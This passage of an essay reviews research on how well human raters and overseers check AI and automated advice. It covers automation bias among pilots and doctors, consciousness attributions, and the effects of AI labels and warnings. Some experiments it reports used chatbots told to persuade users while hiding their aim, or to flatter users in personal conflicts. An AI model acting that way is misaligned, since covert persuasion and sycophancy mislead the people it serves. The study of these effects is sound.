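Dawkins has a possible answer in the evolutionary part of his essay. He thinks consciousness must have evolved to do something. If it helps animals to think well, a machine that thinks well is more likely to have it, and the ratio exceeds 1. But evolution's way of producing an ability may not be the only way. Aeroplanes, for example, fly without feathers. Critics and defenders disagree here about what consciousness is for, and more information about Claude's training would not settle that.

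This also makes it hard to call either man badly calibrated, because calibration is measured against known answers, and nobody has those for consciousness. But both men gave a lot of weight to conversation, which is what a persuasive mimic reproduces best.

### What familiarity and explanation do to the impression

Surveys suggest that many people share a weaker version of these beliefs. In a survey of American adults published in 2024 by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, 67% saw at least some possibility that ChatGPT has conscious experience. People who used such tools more often were more likely to see that possibility, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*.

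If familiarity wore the impression away, we would expect the reverse. However, the survey cannot show that use caused the belief, since people who already find chatbots companionable may use them more. A later experiment, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), makes this explanation more plausible. Among its 410 participants, those who often used social AI, such as the companion app Replika, attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT. After accounting for social AI use, the experiment found no clear effect of how often people used ordinary chatbots. A rater who compares answers about tax law all day may therefore be in quite a different position from someone who chats with an artificial friend every evening.

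Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of explaining how language models work to people who know little about AI. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, they randomly assigned 470 such people to watch one of three short videos or none. One video explained that language models generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Another presented them as useful tools, and the third presented them as companions, comparing a conversation with one to talking to a close friend who truly cares. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how capable language models are of 40 things, from doing computations to feeling love.

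| Video | Average rating across 40 mental capacities |
|---|---|
| None | 2.89 |
| Predicts the next word | 2.80 |
| Useful tool | 2.90 |
| Companion | 3.37 |

Explaining next-word prediction made no reliable difference. Judging from the reported standard errors, it is unlikely to have lowered the average by more than about 0.3 points. The companion video raised the average by about half a point, although some participants may have been repeating what the narrator had just told them.

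Some ratings had little room to improve. People already gave low ratings to capacities such as hunger and fear, and higher ones to capacities such as remembering and communicating, which a person could reasonably credit to a machine that predicts words. A video of under five minutes also teaches far less than an engineer knows. Still, this experiment gives overseers no reason to expect that a short briefing on how models work will remove the impression of a mind.

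### Whether seeing a mind means trusting the advice

Colombatto and colleagues tested whether people who attribute a mind to ChatGPT also rely on it more. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. The choices came from people who had taken an earlier version of the quiz, which let the researchers control how accurate the advice was. Participants also rated how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states. These ratings fell into an intelligence cluster, which included memory and reasoning, and an experience cluster, which included happiness, fear and guilt.

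People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious tended to follow its advice slightly less often (a correlation of −0.10), and the data provided strong evidence against a positive correlation. People who attributed more experience to ChatGPT also followed its advice slightly less, but those who attributed more intelligence to it followed its advice considerably more.

People who saw ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. A survey of trust alone would have suggested that believing a chatbot is conscious leads people to rely on it, but the quiz, which measured what people did, showed no sign of this.

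Earlier research often seemed to show that people trust humanlike machines more, such as self-driving cars with a name, a gender and a voice. But such features can make a machine seem cleverer as well as more capable of feeling, and the separate ratings in the quiz suggest that apparent cleverness may account for most of the extra trust. Reinecke and colleagues predict that people who see chatbots as more humanlike will accept more of the chatbots' wrong answers, but they did not test this themselves. The evidence they cite on language models comes from an experiment in which such people rated a simulated model as more trustworthy, which again measures only stated trust.

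The quiz is weaker evidence about whether people can spot bad advice. Participants disagreed with the advice on 39% of questions and switched on 58% of those. Each question had only two possible answers, so in every disagreement either the participant or the adviser was right. Because the two were about equally accurate overall, the advice was right in about half of the disagreements. Switching raised accuracy only from 62.7% to 63.1%. These averages imply that participants accepted roughly 60% of the correct advice they disagreed with and 57% of the wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. They had almost nothing to judge the advice by, since they saw only the name of a country, with no explanation or statement of confidence.

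In the experiment, some beliefs about an AI's mind were associated with a lower threshold for accepting its advice and others with a higher one, but participants had almost no way to tell good advice from bad. A rater reading a page of argument has more information to judge by, which also gives her more ways to be misled. The findings are correlations, and the causes may run in several directions. The researchers suggest that the capacity for emotion might matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health.

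If the pattern holds for overseers, persuading raters that a model has no feelings would do little to make them more accurate. Persuading them that it is less intelligent than it seems would probably make them accept fewer of its answers, but they would still need a way to tell which answers were wrong.

### Birch's persisting interlocutor

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who co-wrote the quiz experiment paper, assumes that many informed people will go on feeling that somebody is there. In "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto" (2025) he calls this the persisting interlocutor illusion: the sense that a single companion or assistant is present throughout a conversation. He argues that it is an illusion because each step in the conversation is a separate processing event. A data centre in Vancouver may handle one reply, and others in Virginia and Texas the next two. Only the text of the conversation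 carries over, and Birch denies that a text can make successive replies the work of one continuing mind. He compares this to a patient seeing a different doctor at every appointment, since passing detailed transcripts from one doctor to the next would not make them the same person.

Dawkins's view of Claudia shows that partial knowledge can leave the illusion in place. He knew that she would not outlast the file, but he still thought of her as one being who existed as long as the file did. On Birch's account, no single being lasted even that long.

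Birch doesn't expect explanations like this to dispel the illusion. He would rather accept it and stop people from inferring that the companion is conscious, much as people see the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure as unequal without believing that they are. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, describes his three tentative suggestions, which are that chatbots could give users compulsory training before any long-term relationship, encourage them to think of the conversation as role play, and step out of character from time to time. Birch warns developers against simply training models to deny being conscious, because users would suspect a cover-up.

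Birch leaves open whether language models have experiences. The illusion of a humanlike companion gives us no good reason to believe in one, but the system that produces the illusion might have some form of consciousness very unlike ours. Birch thinks current science is too immature to tell.

The reply agrees that users can resist the inference, but argues that they can also resist the illusion. It suggests that background beliefs largely produce the illusion, which would explain why some users are so much more susceptible than others. Few users know that different machines may be handling a chatbot's successive responses, so telling them might prevent the illusion. The reply favors trying both approaches at once. Blocking only the inference might not prevent the harms that worry Birch, because people can neglect their friends for a companion they know is artificial, just as they can for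 television.

An experiment that Reinecke and colleagues describe gives this reply some support. Participants walked through a virtual forest looking for other beings, having been told that the chance of meeting one was either 5% or 95%. The forest was always empty, but those told 95% reported more encounters, and expectation mattered more than whether mist obscured the view. Beliefs can therefore change how often people report detecting someone, though they may do so by lowering the threshold for saying yes, without changing what people see. The failure of the next-word video counts against the reply to some extent, but the video did not cover data centres, and the survey afterwards had no question about whether a single companion persists.

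Some philosophers doubt that the companion is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue against Birch that a character such as Claudia arises in the conversation, as the user and the model each try to predict the other, rather than inside any one copy of the model. On their view, the character can persist even if several copies take turns to produce it. They also question the comparison with doctors, because two doctors with the same notes have different memories and temperaments, while two running copies of the same model behave identically given the same text.

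Keeling and Street borrow an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that a character has a mind. Roughly, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it lets us predict its behaviour efficiently and reliably, in a way that lower-level descriptions do not. The volleyball that Tom Hanks's character talks to in the film *Cast Away* fails this test because its supposed thoughts don't help us predict what it will do. Characters in a game of Dungeons & Dragons also fail, because we can explain everything they do through the minds of the players. A chatbot's character may pass, because nobody could practically predict its next reply by following billions of calculations, but attributing beliefs and aims to it works fairly well.

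A sceptic can reject Dennett's test, and Keeling and Street do not claim to have shown that it is correct. If their argument succeeds, a user who says "it believes this" is not necessarily mistaken. The argument would not vindicate Dawkins even then, because they take no position on whether characters are conscious. Even if a character sincerely believed that a dose of medicine was safe, a rater would still have to look up the dose, because sincere beliefs can be false.

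## Pilots, operators and doctors trained to check a machine's advice

Pilots and control-room operators were checking advice from usually reliable machines decades before people had to rate chatbots' answers. The machines in the early experiments displayed short messages about which button to press. They were not persuasive mimics, so fluent prose can't explain why people followed their advice.

Automation bias, or following a machine instead of checking for oneself, can lead to two kinds of error. An operator who follows wrong advice makes a commission error, which for an overseer is a false acceptance. An operator who misses a problem because the machine did not report it makes an omission error. Complacency means checking a machine too little. Researchers measure it by what people look at, so an operator can be complacent for years without making a mistake, as long as the machine is right.

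### Students in a simulated cockpit

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested whether a computer aid makes people less watchful by comparing students who flew a simulated aircraft with an aid with those who flew without one (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*). Skitka describes the experiment in more detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

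The 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. The eight flights included 100 of these events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. It missed six events, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

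The experimenters warned the students who had the aid that it could miss events and give wrong instructions. They also said that the gauges and map were always right, so any conflict with the aid should have been easy to settle.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses on the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
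| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet when Skitka asked afterwards how reliable the aid had been, the students underrated it. On average, they thought it had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions had been right, when both figures were 94%.

These students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so miscalibrated belief can't explain why they followed it so often when it was wrong. Someone who thinks an aid errs nearly one time in five has good reason to check the gauge. They may have trusted it more during the flights than they reported afterwards, since some had presumably noticed errors by then. They were also taking part for course credit, had a joystick to attend to, and had nothing at stake if they pressed the wrong button.

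The students with the aid still did better overall, as the last two rows of the table show. Skitka's averages imply that they gave about 13 more correct responses per 100 events that the aid handled properly, and about 52 fewer per 100 events that it got wrong. If every event mattered equally, the aid would have done more harm than good only if it had failed on more than about one event in five. But in a real cockpit, one missed warning can matter more than dozens of routine button presses. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) accordingly treated the experiment as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design.

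Professional pilots make such errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens. Holding the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of whether they were held accountable, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing cues they had expected but that were never there. An overseer's account of what she checked may be wrong in the same way.

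In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick trained some participants specifically about automation bias and the errors it causes. The trained participants made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors. The difference makes sense because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check, but nothing prompts her to look for a problem the machine hasn't reported. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error.

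### Telling operators that an aid can fail, and showing them

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They found it in both novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. Complacency arose mainly when several tasks competed for an operator's attention, leaving little for a machine that rarely needed watching, and simple practice did not overcome it. Attention is central to their explanation of both problems.

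"Prevented" is a strong word, and the review should not be taken to mean that training is useless. Skitka's training had already reduced commission errors, and Manzey's own group in Berlin had found that one kind of training could reduce complacency.

In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They told some trainees that the aid could fail, and let others see it fail during practice. They recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis. The trainees who had seen failures checked significantly more, though not always enough. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

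Experiencing one type of failure may not prepare people for another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey ran a similar comparison, also with 24 people, in which the aid sometimes failed to raise an alarm during training. Trainees who had experienced a missed alarm watched more closely for faults the aid had not reported, and made fewer omission errors. But they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told it might fail, and were no better at rejecting a wrong one. They seem to have learned how this aid fails without becoming more careful about machines in general.

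In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students, who looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The students first spent about four hours learning to run the system and diagnose seven faults without help, and had to pass a test. The researchers then introduced an automated aid that diagnosed faults, told the students it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to always cross-check its diagnoses. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

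Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail (20%) accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail (5%). Both groups had the same warning and the same skills, so the difference came from the early failure. Seeing that failure might have made the warning credible, or it might have taught the students what a contradiction looks like on the screen, but the experiment doesn't show which. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because there were only 11 errors.

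Contrary to the researchers' expectations, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead more students to follow a wrong one. Six students did so after 5 correct diagnoses, and five did so after 20. Students who had seen an early failure gradually regained trust, but never to the level of the others. They also checked more throughout the session, looking up 97% of the necessary information, compared with 92% for the others.

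Both groups checked nearly everything, so how much people looked up can explain only part of the difference. Five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. When the researchers questioned them immediately afterwards, four seemed to have taken in little or nothing of the contradiction. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Judged by their mouse clicks, these four would have looked like thorough operators, and a record of which documents a rater opened could mislead her employer in the same way.

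Unlike many overseers, these students could settle whether a diagnosis was right by checking the raw data on the screen. A rater can't confirm a long medical answer with a few clicks. Still, the results suggest that planting known errors in an overseer's work may teach her something a warning does not, provided the errors resemble the ones she will later face.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

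Language models give reasons for their advice, and courses on them usually teach that those reasons can be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors. They had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

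Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary medical resources and, if they wished, consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the suggested next steps.

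Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given altered ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

The average understates the loss on the three altered cases. If the whole loss came from them, it was about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other participants lost nothing, the doctors who consulted it lost around 40 points on each altered case.

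Every participant had taken the training, so the trial shows that these errors persist after training. It doesn't show whether training reduces them, since untrained doctors might have done worse. Testing the training's effect would require giving the same altered recommendations to doctors who had not taken the course.

The study also had no group working without ChatGPT. The comparison group received correct recommendations, which probably raised its scores. A doctor in the other group who ignored every bad recommendation would have lacked that help and might have scored lower without being misled. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore come from the benefit of good advice.

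It is also possible that the altered ChatGPT recommendations would have done as much harm in a referral letter from a respected colleague. The trial can't rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a human. If so, the doctors had no special weakness for machines, and lessons about how language models work would address only part of the problem. An overseer may do better by practising how to test a diagnosis than by learning more about the adviser.

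Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) next tested help given at the moment of decision. They gave 72 doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. These doctors also had AI training, and DecenTrialz, a directory of clinical trials, lists at least 10 hours of it as a requirement for joining the study. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a percentage rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

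According to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The real benefit could therefore be very small or nearly as large as the 14-point loss in the first trial.

The same doctors saw both the benchmark figure and the case ratings, so the design cannot separate their effects. There is some reason to credit the ratings, because a traffic light can flag the three cases that contain errors, while a benchmark score is the same for all six. But the benchmark figure might also have helped by making doctors more suspicious. With half of the cases altered, doctors would do better just by requiring more evidence before accepting the model's advice. The same suspicion could do harm in a clinic where the model is wrong once in 50 cases. A trial with four groups,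 receiving one cue, the other, both or neither, could show which cue helped.

The traffic light may also have looked better in the study than it would in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and the three rating models had no particular tendency to share them. When a language model makes its own mistakes, other models trained on similar text may make the same ones and give them a green light.

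### How far experience protects specialists

Long practice at the task itself might protect people better than a short course about AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The review, *Augmentation or erosion*, gives the radiologists' accuracy by experience:

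| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. This suggests that the experienced radiologists were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, since general distrust of the system would also have led them to reject some correct suggestions.

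Two recent experiments with pathologists seem to give very different estimates of the danger. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an automation bias rate of 7%. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed lung cases with an AI model's predictions. When the prediction was wrong, their final diagnosis matched it 77.5% of the time.

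The two percentages measure different things. Rosbach and colleagues counted 38 cases in which a pathologist was right alone, then wrong after seeing wrong advice. They divided these by all 560 assessments made with AI, including the many in which the advice was right, so the 7% figure understates how often wrong advice misleads pathologists. The lung study divided by only the roughly 120 observations in which the prediction was wrong. But it counted every answer that matched the wrong prediction, including those a pathologist would have got wrong without help, so the 77.5% figure overstates how often the AI caused the error.

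Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a cut-off for one type of genetic test. The AI was a working model with real errors. With its help, the experts' estimates improved on average, but 29 wrong answers became right and 38 right answers became wrong. This is possible because estimates can move closer to the truth in most images and still cross to the wrong side of the cut-off in a few. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may reflect ordinary variation in a person's estimates from day to day.

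On average, the experts' final estimates gave a weight of 0.44 to the AI's number and 0.55 to their own earlier estimate. Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its number), reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15. Only two participants had under five years' experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

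Unlike the mammogram results, this measure can't show whether experience made people better judges of the advice, because it combines reliance on good estimates with reliance on bad ones. An expert who ignored all the advice would get an excellent score. People who were more confident in their answers after seeing the AI's advice had also relied on it more, so confidence is a poor sign that an expert thought independently.

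Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. With the countdown, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The number of spoiled answers stayed the same, but the spoiled estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. A rater with a daily quota works under conditions more like those with the countdown.

Experiments on skin disease also compared doctors with the public. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images and saw an AI prediction for each one. Ten of the predictions were right and two were wrong. Some participants saw only the prediction and the model's confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model.

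| | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanations made people follow the AI more often whether or not it was right. Because the AI made 10 right predictions for every two wrong ones, the explanations still produced the larger overall gain, 7.7 points against 4.8. If people responded the same way to a worse model, the explanations would lose their advantage once the model was right less than about 58% of the time. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about the research, lead author Orson Xu says that for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence".

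Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name skin diseases from photographs without a list of options to choose from. The doctors' accuracy rose by about 21 points with AI help, and the AI's wrong predictions barely affected their accuracy. The researchers concluded that medical expertise protects against bad advice.

But these doctors named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time without help, so there were few correct answers for bad advice to change. If it moved a doctor from one wrong answer to another, it misled her without lowering her score. Harm was easier to detect in the mammogram experiment, which found plenty of it among specialists.

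### Judging a case before seeing the advice

Making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's advice should give them something to compare it with. In the anchoring experiments, people who could recall an answer of their own resisted being influenced by an arbitrary number. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for rules that make people think before they see advice.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of two orders. Some judged each image alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise their answer. Others saw the prediction from the start, then reconsidered the image with it hidden. Columbia DBMI concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first, and the researchers recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing any of the AI's output.

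The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy for the public or the doctors. The recommendation is based mainly on a measure of deference. The researchers called a person deferential if her final answer was never correct on an image that the AI got wrong. Showing the AI's advice first raised the share of deferential people among the public by 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among doctors who read written explanations, it raised the share by 19 points, the largest increase for any of the four types of AI assistance tested.

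Doctors could get this label simply because the images were hard. Each doctor saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong, and without help, doctors were right on an average of 11.5% of such images. At that rate, a doctor who ignored the AI completely would still get all of them wrong roughly 70% to 80% of the time, and so count as deferential. This problem affects both orders, so it can't by itself explain the 19-point gap, but it makes the gap hard to interpret.

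The researchers also report that seeing the advice first led to worse results when the AI was wrong. If overall accuracy was about the same, people who saw the advice first must have made up most of that loss when the AI was right. Judging first may therefore have made people less willing to accept advice in general without helping them recognise bad advice.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the same safeguard with an AI that was getting worse. Their 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians although 18 were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had written its recommendations themselves. These were right for 90% of the first 10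 recordings, 60% of the next 10, 50% of the third 10 and none of the last 10. In the last set, the on-screen picture of the sound also didn't match the recording.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. In the last set, people who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation scored 52%, and people who saw the recommendation first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, this gap could easily be chance, so the study gives little reason to think that judging first does harm. But the study was a fair test of whether judging first protects accuracy, and it showed no benefit.

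The people who judged first were about as accurate on their own at the end as at the beginning. They lost accuracy by abandoning correct answers after the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

That would have been reasonable if the figure had still been true. Suppose a doctor is right about a proportion *h* of heart sounds and the AI about a proportion *a*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the doctor is:

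P(doctor right | disagreement) = *h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)]

If the doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 96%, the chance that she is right when they disagree is 14%, so she should usually defer to the AI. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, that chance is 80%, and she should usually keep her own answer. By committing to an answer first, she learns that she and the AI disagree, but not which of these situations she is in. If she relies on an outdated accuracy figure, she may defer when she shouldn't.

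Counting how often the AI disagrees with the doctor's first answers would give her a clue that it had got worse. If the AI were 96% accurate, she should expect it to disagree with her on about two recordings in 10. In the last set, where the AI was always wrong, it would disagree with her on eight. Few participants seem to have noticed the change. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, three from each group. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 38% said they had noticed a decline, and people who had judged first were no more likely to say so.

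## Readers told that a message is machine-made or false

All the doctors in the ChatGPT trials had learned that the model makes mistakes, so the trials could not show how much that knowledge helped them. In a cleaner test, researchers show everyone the same message and decide at random who learns where it came from, or that it is false. If the groups judge the message differently, the difference is probably due to that information.

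### Essays written to order

In an early experiment of this kind, Jones and Harris (1967, *The Attribution of Attitudes*) gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked them to estimate what its author really thought of Castro. They were told that another student had written the essay to answer an exam question. Some readers saw a question that let the writer choose a side, and others saw one that assigned a side. A second experiment presented the essay as a draft speech for a college debate. Some readers were told that the debater had picked the side, and others that the team's adviser had. Readers gave their estimates on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

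| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answer, writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam answer, instructor chose | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate speech, writer chose | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Debate speech, adviser chose | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

The gaps in the second and fourth rows are half the size of the gaps above them, so in both experiments the essay had about half as much influence on readers who knew that somebody else had picked its side. Those gaps should be close to zero, because an essay written to order should reveal little about its author's views.

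The readers understood the set-up. Those who read an assigned defence of Castro rated the debater's freedom of choice at about 2 on average, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers had written an essay themselves beforehand, on a side the experimenters chose for them, but this made no systematic difference to how they judged the debater.

Readers also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, estimates for the assigned pro-Castro essay had more than eight times the variance of those in any other group. Some readers almost completely discounted the essay and others took it nearly at face value, although all had the same information about how it came to be written.

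Psychologists have argued ever since about why this happens. Jones and Harris considered whether readers thought a debater could have refused the assignment, but readers rated the debaters as having little choice, which counts against this explanation. They thought it more likely that readers took the essay as a sign of how familiar the writer was with pro-Castro arguments. That would be reasonable up to a point, because people who can readily defend a view are probably a little more likely to hold it. To weaken this clue, the third experiment used recorded speeches about racial segregation, and listeners heard the experimenter give the speaker a list of ready-made arguments. The side the speaker took still strongly affected what listeners thought the speaker believed.

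The method may produce part of the result. Readers had to predict the writer's answers to ten statements. A reader with no other evidence may use the essay as her best clue without much confidence in it, and an average score doesn't show how unsure she was. But psychologists have replicated the effect for over 30 years, and not only with opinions about Castro, according to Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, a teaching page on the experiment.

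### Labels that name a machine as the author

Jones and Harris's readers learned something directly relevant to the question they had to answer. A label saying that AI wrote a message is less obviously relevant to whether the message is right. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

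Readers believed the labels. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% said afterwards that the author was an AI, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. But the label had no detectable effect on persuasion. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). So the label is unlikely to have removed even a fifth of the message's effect. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate readers thought the message was.

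Ignoring the label may have been reasonable. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, and the strength of an argument for importing cheaper drugs depends on its evidence, whoever wrote it. The label also described the model favorably, as an expert trained in US policy. Readers might have been more careful with a text labeled "written by a chatbot".

Labels add even less when people already know they are talking to a machine. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. People who saw a prominent AI label moved 13.1 points towards the chatbot's position, compared with 12.6 for those who saw no label. In every group, 98% to 99% of people knew they had talked to a chatbot. Nearly a third of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing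 one.

### Forewarning people about persuasion and flattery

A third group in the British experiment was forewarned, meaning they were told in advance that the chatbot would try to persuade them. They saw the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and an order to hide its goal. Their views moved 6.3 points, about half as far as those of the other groups. They also reported arguing back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

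The disclosure combined several facts, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered. People may have reacted to the chatbot's aim, or to learning that it was supposed to conceal that aim. We also don't know whether the forewarned group ended up closer to the truth, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured only how far people's views moved. A chatbot that argues from facts will often be right, so someone who discounts everything it writes by half also discounts true claims.

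A warning about flattery had much less effect. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Another group's banner added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

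People who saw these warnings trusted the chatbot less and found it less objective, but they were about as sure as everyone else that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The researchers conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence, and suggest that they could give a false sense of protection.

The evidence for that contrast is weaker than the title implies. Both warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which was not significant. Effects this similar give little reason to think that the warnings changed only one judgment. It is safer to conclude that they changed neither much. The experiment also had no group that talked to a franker chatbot, so it can't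 show what share of the flattery's influence a warning removed.

Forewarning may have worked better in the British experiment because of its wording. "It may agree with you even when you are wrong" is a general warning, so a person can accept it and still believe she is right in her own quarrel. The British participants instead read what their particular chatbot was about to do. The tasks also differed, because most people have more invested in a quarrel with a friend than in a policy they have rarely thought about.

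### Videos that viewers know are fake

A deepfake is a video made or altered with AI to show people saying or doing things they never did. Unlike an argument about drug imports, a filmed confession has no value as evidence if the person never made it, so viewers who learn that it is fake should ignore it completely.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments. In the second, 275 Americans watched a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a version with another man's face swapped in. Before the video, some read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and some read a specific warning that this video had been flagged as one. The specific warning appeared before both the real and the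 fake versions. A control group saw a recording in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession.

Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The control group's average guilt rating was −0.29.

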